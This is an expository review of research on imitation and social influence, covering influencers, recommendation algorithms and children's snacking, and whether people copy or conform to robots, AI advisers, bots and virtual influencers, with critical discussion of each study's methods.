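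Evidence on whether children prefer to copy prestigious people is mixed. In one experiment, five-year-olds watched adults get a sticker out of a transparent box while adding pointless steps, such as removing a bolt. The children copied more of these steps from their head teacher than from a visiting researcher or a stranger, but they also knew the head teacher better and were used to obeying her. Chudek and colleagues avoided both problems by using two strangers. Onlookers watched one closely and ignored the other, yet children aged two to seven copied the pointless steps of both equally.

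### Parasocial relationships

Prestige bias concerns what other people think of a model, but Donald Horton and Richard Wohl were interested in how the model seems to treat the viewer. In 1956, they described how radio, television and film audiences met famous people as if these people belonged to their own circle. Reagle's *Parasocial relationships, 'stans', and 'try guys'* quotes their definition of the para-social relationship, a "seeming face-to-face relationship between spectator and performer". Performers worked hard to create this illusion of intimacy, for example by talking to the camera as though to one person.

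A parasocial relationship is one-sided because the viewer may know details of the performer's home and family life, while the performer does not know that the viewer exists. Influencers can make the relationship less one-sided by answering a few comments, which lets other followers hope for a reply too. The performer does not have to be real, so the term also covers relationships with virtual influencers, which are computer-generated characters with their own followers.

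A parasocial bond could increase copying because fans watch for longer, which gives them more chances to learn what the influencer does, and because they may trust the influencer's recommendations as they would a friend's. Healthy Eating Research reports that when children and adolescents see an influencer as attractive and similar to themselves, they form stronger parasocial relationships and express stronger intentions to buy. However, a child who says they want a product may never ask for it.

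### Whether fame in one field carries over to another

Bandura's theory and theories of prestige bias and parasocial relationships all predict that people will copy a famous footballer's training routine. They differ on whether people will also copy the footballer's diet, skincare or investments.

Henrich and Gil-White predicted that people who succeed in one area would also have influence in others. A hunter may owe his success to his bow, his tracking, his sleep or his charm necklace, and a learner who cannot tell which should copy all of them. Some of what the learner copies will be useless, but that may do less harm than missing the thing that matters. Parasocial theory also suggests that influence will spread to other areas, but for a different reason. People ask friends about many subjects in which the friends have no expertise, so a footballer who feels like a friend could influence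 a fan's choice of shampoo. This influence should depend on how close the fan feels, so an influencer with a small but devoted audience might have more of it than a much more famous stranger.

Bandura's account implies that a footballer's fame will draw attention to a shampoo they endorse, but that people will copy the choice only if they expect it to work for them. Fame could still raise that expectation when the product's benefit is social, because using what an admired person uses may itself impress others.

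There is little experimental evidence on whether a person's influence in one domain carries over to others, and what exists suggests the effect is narrow. Chudek and colleagues showed three- and four-year-olds two adults, one of whom received more attention from onlookers. The children tended to share that adult's preferences, but when the adult had shown preferences only about food, or only about objects, the children followed the adult only in that domain. In 2019, Jiménez and Mesoudi knew of no other experiment on the question. Preschoolers' choices between unfamiliar snacks are weak evidence of how adults respond to a celebrity's investment tip.

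Famous people seem to influence opinion outside their fields, but this could have more than one explanation. Jiménez and Mesoudi suggest that some traits, such as intelligence or persistence, help people succeed in many fields, so it would make sense to trust a successful person outside their own field. Famous people may also be influential because more people hear their opinions.

A famous name does not always influence people. Acerbi and Tehrani attributed the same quotations to famous people such as Vincent van Gogh and to invented ones such as Winston Perkins, and the famous names made no difference to how much readers liked the quotations. Liking a quotation takes no expertise and involves no risk, so readers had little need to rely on the name. Prestige should matter more where people find it hard to judge for themselves, as with supplements or investments, where copying the wrong person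 also does the most damage.

### How recommendation systems choose the models

Viewers have to see an influencer before they can judge the influencer's status or charm. Most platforms now order their feeds by predicted engagement, so the posts a user is judged most likely to react to appear near the top. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* reports that in April 2023 Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying, reposting and lingering on a post for at least two minutes. TikTok's system reportedly predicted how long someone would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment on it.

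In The Conversation's *Social media algorithms warp how people learn from each other, research shows*, William Brady, a social psychologist at Northwestern University, explained that people are inclined to learn from information that comes from prestigious people, concerns their own group, or is moral or emotional. These inclinations are useful in a small community, because prestigious people have usually succeeded at something and everyone needs to know who is breaking the rules. But people also click on this kind of information, so social media algorithms built to maximise engagement amplify it whether or not it teaches anyone anything useful.

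Brady added that people can fake prestige online, which makes it a poor sign of success. Jiménez and Mesoudi consider other people's attention much harder to fake than a confident manner. Both can be right, because attention is easier to fake online than in a village, where everyone can see who is listening to whom. An influencer can buy followers, and an account may have a large audience only because the platform's software showed it to many people.

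*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much Twitter's ranking changed which accounts people saw. It compared two versions of the same people's feeds from February 2023, one ranked by engagement and one chronological. In a politically balanced group of 376 users, about 22,900 accounts appeared in the chronological feeds and about 11,800 in the ranked ones. Elon Musk, who owned the platform, appeared in 94 people's chronological feeds and 179 people's ranked feeds. Six of the ten most widely seen accounts in the chronological feeds were news organisations, and none of those six was in the top ten of the ranked feeds.

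The researchers also measured how concentrated exposure was on a few accounts, from 0 (all accounts reach equally many people) to 1 (the greatest possible concentration). The chronological feeds scored 0.24 and the ranked feeds 0.46, so the ranked feeds offered these users a much smaller set of accounts to imitate. Accounts gained more visibility if they posted agitating material or if Musk replied to them or reposted them. These are correlations from about two weeks on one platform, and part of the pattern reflects what users had engaged with before.

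A feed can also change whom people follow. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, ran an experiment on the same platform in summer 2023, around the time Musk renamed it X. They randomly assigned users to the chronological or the algorithmic feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among those who had previously used the chronological feed, 11.7 per cent of the people switched to the algorithmic feed followed at least one conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who stayed. The switchers' views on several political issues also became more conservative, but their party loyalties did not change.

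Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The researchers attribute this to people continuing to follow accounts the algorithm had introduced, so a few weeks of recommendations could shape what they saw long afterwards. A post can also persuade someone by argument or by bringing an issue to mind, so the change in opinion may not be imitation.

Brady and colleagues have also tested whether amplification changes what people regard as normal. The preprint *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four preregistered studies on a simulated platform, with a total of 7,295 participants. Engagement ranking filled feeds with moral, emotional and partisan political posts. Participants then overestimated how often people post such content, and those who did expressed stronger intentions to post more of it. In Bandura's terms, the ranking made it seem that many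 models were doing the same thing.

*Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (Kellogg Insight, 2026) describes a field experiment in which Brady's team randomly assigned 2,000 users of the social network Bluesky to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US election. After the election, people with an engagement-based feed saw 57 per cent more political posts than people with a chronological one, and they overestimated how much the people in their network disliked the other political side. But they did not interact more with partisan, emotional or toxic posts, and almost nobody in the study interacted with such posts at all.

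People who saw more toxic posts thought their network was less tolerant of toxic language than it really was. Brady suggested that they had also seen the angry replies. This fits Bandura's theory, because a model whom others shout down is a punished model. The results from the simulated and real feeds don't directly contradict each other, because wanting to post something is different from replying to someone else's post. But the Bluesky result is a good reason not to assume that people imitate whatever an algorithm shows them.

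### Direct influence and the two-step flow

Researchers once thought the media mostly influenced people through someone they knew. Paul Lazarsfeld and colleagues studied voters in an Ohio county during the 1940 presidential campaign and proposed a two-step flow, in which ideas passed from newspapers and radio to opinion leaders, who followed the news closely, and then to their less attentive friends, relatives and workmates.

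Influencers only partly resemble the opinion leaders in Lazarsfeld's two-step flow model, in which ideas pass from the media to opinion leaders and then to people they know. Those opinion leaders could answer people's objections in person. An influencer reaches most followers only through a screen, so for them the influencer is part of the media and the second step is missing.

Bandura argued that influence can take different paths, and that television can change people's judgements and behaviour before a local leader adopts them. He cited a 1978 study in which Watt and van den Berg compared several theories of media influence and found most support for a direct flow from media to the public. But the behaviour in that study was heavily publicised and could bring benefits without risks. When a new practice takes time or money and failure would hurt them, Bandura expected people to check with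 others before acting.

Bandura described two routes by which media influence behaviour, one direct and one socially mediated. Suppose a fitness influencer posts a video with a training plan for new runners. One viewer follows the plan alone, which is direct influence. Another uses a link under the video to join a running club, where other members correct his stride and notice when he is absent. His sister, who has never seen the influencer, joins because he did. Bandura thought that most changes in behaviour happen in social settings like the club, since a video cannot provide individual guidance or company.

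A trial that compares viewers with non-viewers would count the sister as a non-viewer who took up running, and so underestimate the influencer's total effect. A trial that measures people alone, minutes after a video, avoids this problem but misses influence that passes from viewers to people they know.

### Why followers may resemble influencers already

Surveys often find that people who watch a behaviour more also do it more. In 2014, for example, researchers found that children who watched food brands' videos on YouTube ate unhealthy food more often. But an interest in unhealthy food could have led to both the watching and the eating, as the 2025 review *Digital Marketing of Unhealthy Foods and Non-alcoholic Beverages to Children and Adolescents* points out. The same problem affects any comparison between an influencer's followers and everyone else, because followers choose whom to follow.

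An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. In a group of 200 children, half love sweets. The sweet-lovers eat 10 sweet snacks a week and the others eat 4. An influencer who posts about sweets attracts 80 of the 100 sweet-lovers but only 20 of the others. Following her makes any child eat one extra snack a week.

| | Followers | Non-followers |
|---|---|---|
| Children who love sweets | 80 children, 11 snacks each | 20 children, 10 snacks each |
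| Other children | 20 children, 5 snacks each | 80 children, 4 snacks each |
| Average per child | 9.8 snacks | 5.2 snacks |

In a survey, followers would report eating 4.6 more snacks a week than non-followers, although the influencer causes only one of them. The correlation between following and snacking would be 0.69. If a researcher randomly assigned half of each group to follow her, those assigned to follow would average 8 snacks a week and the rest 7, and the correlation would fall to 0.16. If the influencer had no effect, the correlation in the survey would still be 0.6.

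Comparing children within each row gives the right answer, one snack, and researchers try to do this when they adjust for earlier preferences. But in real life they never have such a clean measure of who loves sweets. Recommendation systems add to this problem by inferring people's tastes from what they watch and then showing them more of the same. A child who has never followed the influencer may see her because he already likes sweets.

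In *The Impact of Social Media Influencers on Children's Dietary Behaviors*, Smit, Buijs and colleagues (2020) surveyed 453 children aged 8 to 12 three times at yearly intervals. According to a 2024 review, *The food and beverage cues in digital marketing model*, the more often children watched video blogs, the more unhealthy drinks they consumed two years later, but they did not eat more unhealthy snacks. The later drinking cannot have caused the earlier viewing, but parents who allow a lot of screen time may also keep more fizzy drinks in the house. The survey also relied on the children's own reports, and it is unclear why influencers would affect what children drink but not their snacks.

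### Experiments on what influencers make people do

Random assignment avoids the problem that followers choose whom to follow. *Social Media Influencer Marketing and Children's Food Intake* (Coates, Hardman and colleagues, 2019) reports an early trial of this kind with 176 children aged 9 to 11. The children looked at mock Instagram profiles of two real video bloggers, a man of 23 and a woman of 26. Both were among the ten most popular in the UK, with 4 and 12 million Instagram followers, according to NEJM Journal Watch. One group saw the bloggers with unhealthy food, another with healthy food and a third with non-food items such as trainers. The researchers then offered the children healthy and unhealthy snacks and measured what they ate.

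The University of Liverpool reported that children who had seen the unhealthy food ate 32 per cent more calories from unhealthy snacks, and 26 per cent more calories overall, than children who had seen no food. Those who had seen the healthy food did not eat significantly more healthy snacks, or more in total, than the children who had seen no food.

This is good evidence that the pictures changed what children ate, at least for a few minutes, but weaker evidence that the children copied the influencers. No group saw the same unhealthy food without an influencer, so the pictures may just have made children want something sweet. The study also had no group that saw an unknown adult with the food, so we can't tell whether the bloggers' fame mattered. The result for healthy food is also evidence against simple copying, since children who were copying the bloggers' choices should have eaten more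 of it.

Bandura's theory is consistent with both results. Every child already knew how to eat a biscuit, so the bloggers could only prompt them to eat one. A prompt works best when people already expect to enjoy what follows, and most nine-year-olds expect to enjoy chocolate more than carrots. But this explanation came after the results. A fairer test would offer children a healthy food and an unhealthy food that they liked equally, and vary which one the influencer ate.

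Studies that measure eating are much less common for digital marketing than for television, which researchers have been testing this way for longer. The 2024 review of food marketing listed only two on influencers and snacks. Other studies ask people what they like, remember eating or intend to buy. Their answers can show that an influencer has made a product more appealing, but they are a poor substitute for watching what people do, because ticking a box takes almost no effort, while a purchase costs money and an exercise programme takes hard work and several evenings a week. The snacks in the Liverpool trial were free and right in front of the children, so its percentages cannot be applied to gym memberships or trainers.

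### Whether labelling paid promotion reduces copying

Many countries require influencers to disclose when a company has paid them. In theory, disclosure reduces copying by changing how viewers interpret what they see. When an influencer smiles while eating a chocolate bar, she appears to be enjoying it, but her smile is much weaker evidence about the taste if viewers know she was paid to smile.

Researchers tested whether an advertising disclosure changes how much children eat of a snack promoted by an influencer. Of the 151 children in the study, aged 9 to 11, about a third watched a YouTube video in which an influencer promoted something other than food. The others watched a video promoting an unhealthy snack, and half of them saw a version with a disclosure that it was advertising. All the children could then eat as much as they liked of the promoted snack and a rival brand. The disclosure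 did not reduce how much of the promoted snack they ate. If anything, children who saw it ate more.

For a disclosure to work, a child has to notice it, understand that payment gives someone a reason to exaggerate, and remember this when the food appears. Even then, the child may want the snack, because most children already know what chocolate tastes like and do not have to rely on the influencer's opinion. The disclosure may also have drawn the child's attention to the brand.

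Sponsorship labels might help more when viewers have to rely on the influencer's word, such as a claim that a face cream works in six weeks. Adults are also better than nine-year-olds at recognising a sales pitch. But devoted fans may not mind that the influencer is being paid, and may buy the product partly to support them. Some may even take a sponsorship deal as proof that the influencer is successful. Labels are worth having because viewers deserve to know who is paying, but showing children less snack advertising is more likely to protect them than labelling it.

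## Whether robots, bots and virtual influencers are copied as people are

Unlike the two video bloggers in the Liverpool snack trial, who were real people and could taste what they promoted, some of the figures people now watch and talk to are robots, chatbots or computer-generated characters.

Bandura's theory does not require a model to be human. He counted a written manual as a model, and a robot can show people how to fold a shirt. It is harder to predict whether they will follow its example. People use what happens to a model to judge what would happen to them, which works best when the model is like them. A robot does not get tired or gain weight, so a runner could learn very little from its success with a training plan.

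### Computers as social actors

In the 1990s Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves argued that people automatically apply the habits they use with one another to any machine that gives social cues, such as speech or praise, even though they know it is a machine. If this theory, called "computers are social actors" (CASA), is right, people's habits of learning from one another should extend to machines.

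In the founding experiment, published in 1994, Nass and colleagues tested whether people are as polite to computers as they are to each other. People give kinder feedback to someone who asks "How did I do?" than to a third party who asks about that person. In the experiment, a computer taught each participant some facts about American life, gave a test, and then praised its own teaching. Participants then rated the computer, either on the same machine or on an identical one in another room. Those who stayed at the same machine rated it 5.6 on average, compared with 4.5 among those who moved.

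*Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions*, a review of research on conversational characters, describes other experiments that found similar habits. People preferred computers that flattered them, and they liked a computer better when it praised another computer than when it praised itself. They also cooperated more with a computer assigned to their own colour team.

Reeves and Nass used evolution to explain why people respond socially to computers. For almost all of human history, only living things behaved socially, so people never needed a separate way of reacting to machines that did. They concluded that everyone responds socially to computers, however much they know about them. This makes the theory easy to test, since people who have grown up with computers should be as polite to them as the students of 1994 were.

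Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 participants and did not find the original effect. Both groups gave the computer an average of 5.7. Heyselaar suggested that people treat a machine socially only while the technology is new. The original participants used computers every day, but mainly for email and word processing, so a computer that discussed its own performance was new to them.

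Heyselaar acknowledged another explanation, which is that people now expect computers to share data. Participants who moved to the second machine may have assumed that the first would receive their answers, and been polite to both. The original result may also have been a fluke, because it came from only ten people in each group. In that case there would be no change over 30 years to explain.

Researchers have responded to this result in different ways. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that the theory should still apply to chatbots, which are newer than desktop computers and give much richer social cues. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes a revised version of the theory, in which people who spend a lot of time with machines develop separate habits for them. Someone who interrupts a voice assistant without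 apologising, but still says "thanks" at the end, may have such habits. *One size fits all?* is more sceptical, because people in its experiment were less considerate towards robots than towards other people, even after the researchers had adapted the task to suit robots.

Being polite to a machine is also different from imitating it. A person can thank a robot warmly and ignore its example, or copy a useful technique from a machine that doesn't seem sociable. Researchers who want to know whether people copy machines need to have a machine do something and then watch what people do.

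### Xu's experiment with a recycling robot

In *A mini imitation game* (2023), Kun Xu, a communication researcher at the University of Florida, tested Bandura's theory with a small humanoid robot called NAO. The analysis covered 128 students with an average age of 20, three-quarters of them women. The students thought they were helping to test a prototype robot and a new recycling system for the campus.

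Each student first used a computer to sort green plants, plush toys, plastic bags and hair dye bottles into compost, hazardous, recyclable or residual waste. Xu took these categories from the rules of Kyoto, Berlin and Shanghai so that knowing the campus rules would help little. The student then went to a table where the robot sat with four empty bins, greeted it and asked why it was there. The student chose an item and put an object representing it in the robot's hand, and the robot dropped it into a bin. After the robot sorted all four items, the student returned to the computer and sorted them again. Xu had warned the students that the robot might be wrong.

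Xu randomly varied what the robot said about the results of its sorting. Some students heard about good results, for example that recycling plush toys saves energy and helps people in developing countries. Others heard about bad ones, such as workers suffering harsh conditions when they bleach old toys. A third group heard nothing about results. Xu also varied whether the robot introduced itself as an instructor trained in recycling or as a fellow learner with little knowledge.

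Xu measured what he called modelling behaviour by taking the items on which a student and the robot first disagreed and calculating the share that the student changed to match the robot. A student who disagreed about all four items and changed one scored 2.5 out of 10. The average score was 6.93, so students typically changed their answers on about two-thirds of the items they had disagreed about. However, no group sorted the items twice without seeing the robot, and no group watched a person sort them, so the average cannot be used to tell whether a robot is as influential as a person.

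Xu's hypotheses were about indirect effects, the part of a difference that occurs through something else the researcher measured. For example, hearing about good results might give students a better opinion of the sorting's consequences, which might make them more willing to follow the robot, which might lead them to change their answers. Xu estimated each link in the chain and multiplied the estimates.

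Two of the chains include social presence (the feeling that a machine is an actual social being) and identification (the sense of being like a model or sharing its point of view). Xu reasoned that people could hardly identify with a robot unless they first felt it was some kind of social being. All the chains in the table end with willingness to follow the robot and then a change of answer.

| Comparison | What the effect runs through | Estimate (10-point scale) | 95% interval |
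|---|---|---|---|
| Good results rather than bad | Perceived influence of the sorting | 0.18 | 0.02 to 0.50 |
| No stated results rather than bad | Perceived influence of the sorting | 0.17 | 0.002 to 0.43 |
| Good results rather than bad | Perceived influence, then identification | 0.04 | 0.0002 to 0.13 |
| Good results rather than bad | Perceived influence, social presence, then identification | 0.02 | 0.0012 to 0.06 |
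| No stated results rather than bad | Perceived influence, social presence, then identification | 0.02 | 0.0002 to 0.06 |
| Instructor rather than fellow | Perceived expertise | 0.24 | 0.02 to 0.60 |
| Instructor rather than fellow | Perceived expertise, then trust | 0.05 | 0.002 to 0.13 |

Xu counted the hypotheses as supported because none of the intervals includes zero. But several come very close to zero, so slightly different data could have changed that conclusion. The effects are also tiny. An estimate of 0.18 on a ten-point scale means students gave way on about two more disagreements in every hundred. For the chains through social presence, the increase is about two in a thousand.

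An indirect effect also does not show that the groups behaved differently overall, because other influences may cancel it out. *You, We and I, Robot*, from the University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications, overlooks this when it reports that students were significantly more likely to imitate the robot after hearing about good results, or nothing about results, than after hearing about bad ones. Xu's main results support only the indirect effects, and he reported the total effects in a supplement.

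Another problem is that Xu asked students about their willingness to follow the robot after they had made their final choices, whereas the chain assumes that they became willing first and then changed their answers. Changing their answers may have caused the willingness they reported, since someone who has just changed three answers to match a robot will probably agree that she was "open to influence" from it. The questions about identification are also a problem, because some asked whether students understood the robot's reasons. A student could understand why a robot put a toy in a bin without feeling similar to the robot.

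Even so, the results follow the pattern Bandura would expect. Students rated the sorting almost as highly when they heard nothing about its results (an average of 4.51 out of 5) as when they heard good news (4.60). This resembles the 1965 Bobo doll experiment, in which children copied an unrewarded adult about as much as a rewarded one. The comparison is loose because nobody rewarded or punished Xu's robot. It only described how recycling affects other people, which is closer to giving reasons than to vicarious reinforcement.

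### Whether the students imitated the robot or took its advice

Every student already knew how to assign an item to a category, having done so four times before meeting the robot, so the robot demonstrated only which category to choose. A sticker on the correct bin might have changed as many answers as the robot did. Bandura made the same objection to Miller and Dollard's experiments, in which children followed a leader to one of two boxes.

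The students also had a good reason to take advice. The task was unfamiliar, the rules came from three foreign cities, and half of the students had met a robot that claimed to be trained for the task. Xu's largest indirect effect was through perceived expertise, which is what makes people take advice from a stranger. His measure of behaviour, adapted from earlier research on conformity, cannot distinguish students who copied the robot from those who trusted its knowledge or felt awkward about contradicting it.

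Xu could have given students new items, such as a wool jumper and a tin of paint, to see whether they had learned a rule from the robot or only four answers. Alternatively, two robots could have put the same items in the same bins by different methods, one emptying the bottles first and the other sorting by material. If students then used the method of the robot they had watched, this would show that they had learned more than where each item went.

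### Children copying a robot's odd gestures

Pusceddu, Cocchella and colleagues (2025), in *Who will you imitate?*, came closer to testing imitation because they measured how children moved. Seventy-two Italian schoolchildren aged 9 to 14 played a miming game with a NAO robot in groups of four. The children had already met the robot in a programming course, so it was not completely new to them.

The robot named four actions, and the children mimed each one before seeing the robot's version. The robot waved and mimed driving a car in the ordinary way, but it celebrated by slowly raising one arm and saying "hurray" in a flat voice, and it mimed flying like a gliding plane instead of flapping. The children then repeated all four actions with the robot, to a popular Italian song.

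For the two odd gestures, the children used an unusual style in 21.5 per cent of attempts before they saw the robot's version and 43.8 per cent afterwards. For the two ordinary gestures, the rate stayed at about 2 per cent, so the children were not simply getting sillier as the game went on. They also copied the robot without being asked in about a third of the pauses after its demonstrations. This is good evidence that children will copy a robot's particular way of moving.

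It is less clear that the children learned much from the robot. It performed the gestures alongside them, and Bandura compared this kind of copying to drawing a car parked in front of you. The children may also have thought that copying was part of the game. More than half of the time, they did the odd actions in the ordinary way, even though the robot stood on the teacher's desk and explained the rules.

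The children's own accounts were misleading, which is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people whom they copy. About 70 per cent said they had imitated the robot, and another 22 per cent said they sometimes had. They may have been giving the answer they thought was right, or thinking of the ordinary gestures, where copying the robot looked the same as doing the usual thing.

The children also seemed to influence each other. In ten of the groups, one child usually went first. The others used the robot's odd style 71 per cent of the time when that child used it, and 25 per cent of the time when that child did not. Pusceddu and colleagues concluded that children would rather imitate a peer than a robot. But a child who flaps her arms to mime flying may be acting out of habit rather than copying another child. Friends in the same group may also have shared an opinion of the robot before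 anyone moved. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to tell one child in each group which style to use.

None of the groups had a human in the robot's place. Studies of younger children have made that comparison, and Pusceddu and colleagues report that children aged one to three imitate people more often and more accurately than they imitate robots. The same gap may not exist at age 12, because children's views of robots change quickly. In one study, three-year-olds were more inclined to trust a human play partner than a robot, while seven-year-olds were more inclined to trust the robot.

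### Group pressure from robots

There is more research on whether people conform to robots than on whether they imitate them. Most of it adapts Solomon Asch's experiments from the 1950s, in which a participant had to say which of three lines matched a fourth. The answer was obvious, but the other people in the room were actors who sometimes all gave the same wrong answer. On those trials, participants went along with the group about a third of the time, although a quarter of them never did.

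In *Children conform, adults resist*, Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) repeated this with three NAO robots called Snap, Crackle and Pop. The robots had different voices and eye colours, moved slightly while they waited, and occasionally looked at the participant after answering. They gave wrong answers on 12 of the 18 trials.

The 60 adults did the task alone, with three human actors, or with the three robots. The human actors made the adults much less accurate on trials where the actors gave wrong answers, and 83 per cent of the adults' mistakes matched the actors' answers. The robots had no detectable effect. This challenged the theory of Nass and Reeves, since adults who automatically treated the robots as people should have felt some pressure to agree with them.

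The researchers then tested 43 children aged seven to nine, either alone or with the robots. Smithsonian Magazine reported that the children were right 87 per cent of the time when alone and 75 per cent with the robots. When the robots were wrong, 74 per cent of the children's mistakes matched the robots' answer. The children did no worse on trials where the robots were right, so the robots were not merely distracting them.

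The study by Vollmer and colleagues is not enough to show that children respond to robots as they do to other people. It did not test children with human actors, because it is difficult to get several children to play along convincingly. The researchers also accepted that the children might have been deferring to the adult who had brought the robots in. The NAO robots were only 58 centimetres tall, so adults might have given more weight to robots of their own size.

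Later studies have had mixed results on whether people conform to robots. *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (2025) lists two experiments in which people conformed to a group of robots and two in which they did not. The difficulty of the task may explain some of the disagreement. According to *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people conform less to robots and virtual characters than to humans on simple visual tasks, but robots have more influence when the answer is uncertain, such as when people judge someone's emotions. The age difference has been more consistent. *Persuasion, pride and prejudice* (September 2026) still reports that children under ten tend to conform to robots and that adults have resisted in many studies.

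Psychologists distinguish between conforming because you think others may be right (informational influence) and conforming to be accepted or avoid disapproval (normative influence). Only informational influence can explain much of people's conformity to a group of machines, unless they want a machine's approval.

Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues (2026), in *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, tried to measure the two separately. They asked 60 American adults to play an assistant doctor choosing between two diagnoses. Each participant saw one symptom and up to three earlier diagnoses from human or AI clinicians. These clues were independent and each was right two-thirds of the time, so each should have doubled the odds of the diagnosis it supported. If the symptom and one clinician both pointed to appendicitis, for example, the odds were four to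 one, a probability of 80 per cent.

Participants chose the diagnosis suggested by the symptom 84 per cent of the time when human clinicians supported it and 78 per cent of the time when AI clinicians did. The researchers also estimated how much weight participants gave each kind of clue, where 1 is the mathematically correct weight. Human advice got 1.00 and AI advice 0.87, which means participants treated an AI diagnosis as multiplying the odds by about 1.8 instead of 2. The symptom they had seen for themselves got 1.41, which shows that they trusted their own evidence too much and did not simply defer to either kind of clinician.

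Zhong and colleagues attributed the extra weight for humans to normative influence. That is a strange name for it, because the human clinicians were only names in an imaginary medical record and could not have disapproved of anyone. Participants may instead have doubted that the AI was as accurate as the instructions said, as the researchers acknowledge. The preference for humans was small and disappeared in a second experiment, in which the advisers differed in accuracy, so it resembles mild doubt about AI more than a social bond with doctors.

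Machines can also influence people they are not addressing. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes an experiment in which watching a robot persuade another artificial agent changed people's liking for a topic more than hearing the robot's arguments directly. This is closer to Bandura's idea of learning by observation than an Asch experiment is, since the agent being persuaded acted as a model. But the watchers also heard the robot's arguments, and the reported change was in how much they liked the topic, not in what they did.

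### The AI label in a cooperation game

Describing one member of a group as an AI might weaken the group's influence if people copy others partly because they see them as fellow members. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) tested this with 236 people in an online game.

Each group had three people and one computer-controlled player. In each of ten rounds, every player received 100 tokens and decided how many to put into a shared pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four players. If everyone contributed everything, each would end the round with 150 tokens. A player who kept all 100 while the other three contributed everything would end with 212.5, so there was always a temptation to let the others contribute.

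Some groups believed the fourth player was human and others that it was an AI. The researchers also programmed it to contribute everything, nothing, or the group's average from the previous round. They predicted that people would contribute less with an AI in the group.

People did not contribute detectably less. Average contributions began at about 40 to 50 tokens and declined to about 30 to 40, whichever label people had seen. Because a small study can miss a real difference, the researchers also ran a test that ruled out a difference of more than five tokens. They chose that threshold after registering their plan, which makes the test a little less convincing. The results were much the same after they excluded the 44 participants who had doubted what they were told about the group.

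For each extra token that the rest of the group had contributed in one round, a participant gave about 0.14 tokens more in the next, and this relationship was no weaker with an AI in the group. The researchers saw this as evidence that people respond to the group's behaviour and not to the label. However, they had randomly assigned the bot's contributions but not those of the two other humans, and it made little difference whether the bot gave everything or nothing.

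This was probably because nobody could see what the bot did. After each round the players learned only the group's total, so they could not tell a generous AI from a generous human. The experiment is good evidence that an AI's mere presence did not spoil cooperation, but it hardly tests whether people copy an AI, because observational learning requires a model whose behaviour people can see. Mutzner and colleagues recognised this limit and suggested that the label might matter once people could tell which actions were the AI's.

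An earlier experiment suggests that people respond differently to a bot when they know it is one. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, describe how Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues paired people with a human or a bot for repeated rounds of a game in which each player could cooperate or exploit the other. With only two players, each person knew who had done what. The researchers sometimes lied to people about which kind of partner they had. Bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but lost this advantage when people knew that they were bots.

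The number of machines may also matter. Makovi and colleagues found that people cooperated less when they believed all their partners were machines. Each of Mutzner's groups included two other humans, which may have been enough to keep people behaving as they would in any group of strangers.

### Virtual influencers compared with human ones

*From anthropomorphism to prosocial intention* describes virtual influencers as personas that communicate on behalf of brands and causes. Some look almost photorealistic, while others resemble anime characters. Lil Miquela, one of the best known, is openly presented as artificial in her posts. Companies can use generative AI to produce the pictures, videos and captions, but people usually still decide the character's purpose and what it promotes.

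In Bandura's terms, a virtual influencer is a symbolic model, like the cartoon cat that children copied in the 1963 experiment. It can show how a jacket looks with a certain pair of boots about as well as a photograph can, but it has no skin, so it cannot provide evidence that a face cream works. Viewers who understand this should discount its recommendations most for products whose value depends on what they do to the body.

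One experiment with health supplements fits this expectation. *Persuasive differences between human and virtual influencers in health supplement advertising* reports that participants liked the advertisement more, and were more inclined to buy the product, when the influencer was human. The differences were about 0.6 to 0.7 points on the rating scales. But the experiment had only 120 participants, and it did not include a second product, such as sunglasses, for comparison, so it cannot show that the differences arose because the human influencer has a body.

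Two meta-analyses by the same team compared virtual influencers with human ones. *Integrating Frameworks in Human-Computer Interaction* (Looi, Chu and Liu, 2025) pooled 75 experiments with 27,711 participants and found virtual influencers generally less persuasive, especially in how people perceived them and felt about them. *A Meta-Analytic Comparison of Human Influencers and Virtual Influencers Across Different Levels* (Chu, Looi and Liu, 2026) analysed 46 experimental studies. It also found that people had less favourable attitudes to virtual influencers and their messages, but virtual influencers matched human ones in their effect on people's intentions and behaviour.

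The result for behaviour is the most relevant to imitation, but it should be interpreted cautiously. Finding no difference between two averages does not prove that they are equal, as the extra test in the cooperation experiment illustrates. Advertisers also often measure behaviour by clicks or likes, and a person can click on a strange-looking character out of curiosity. Still, the results suggest that low ratings should not be treated as a sign of low influence, because people can find a character unappealing and still act on what it shows them.

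Both meta-analyses found that the number of followers mattered. Virtual influencers did worse than human ones when the experiment showed a low follower count or none, but Chu and colleagues found almost no difference when the count was high. Prestige bias would predict this, although experiments that display a high count may differ from the others in many other ways.

It is less clear how human a virtual influencer should look. Chu and colleagues found that human-like characters did better than anime-like ones on people's perceptions and intentions. But MediaCat's *Influencer study* reports an experiment by Venciute and colleagues in which cartoonish characters performed as well as real people and better than realistic virtual characters. A nearly perfect imitation of a human may make people uneasy or suspicious in a way that an obvious cartoon doesn't. Both findings may be right, because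 an average over many characters and products could easily hide cases like this.

### Telling viewers that a figure is artificial

*The Impact of Realism and AI Disclosure on Virtual Influencer Effectiveness* reports a field experiment with more than 1.8 million consumers. This is a better test of whether a label changes behavior than a laboratory study, because people scrolling through a feed can miss a label that laboratory participants would notice. The experiment varied how human the virtual influencers looked and whether viewers were told that the influencers were AI-generated. More human-looking characters got more engagement. Disclosure reduced both clicks on the link and the number of people who watched at least three seconds of the video, particularly for highly realistic characters.

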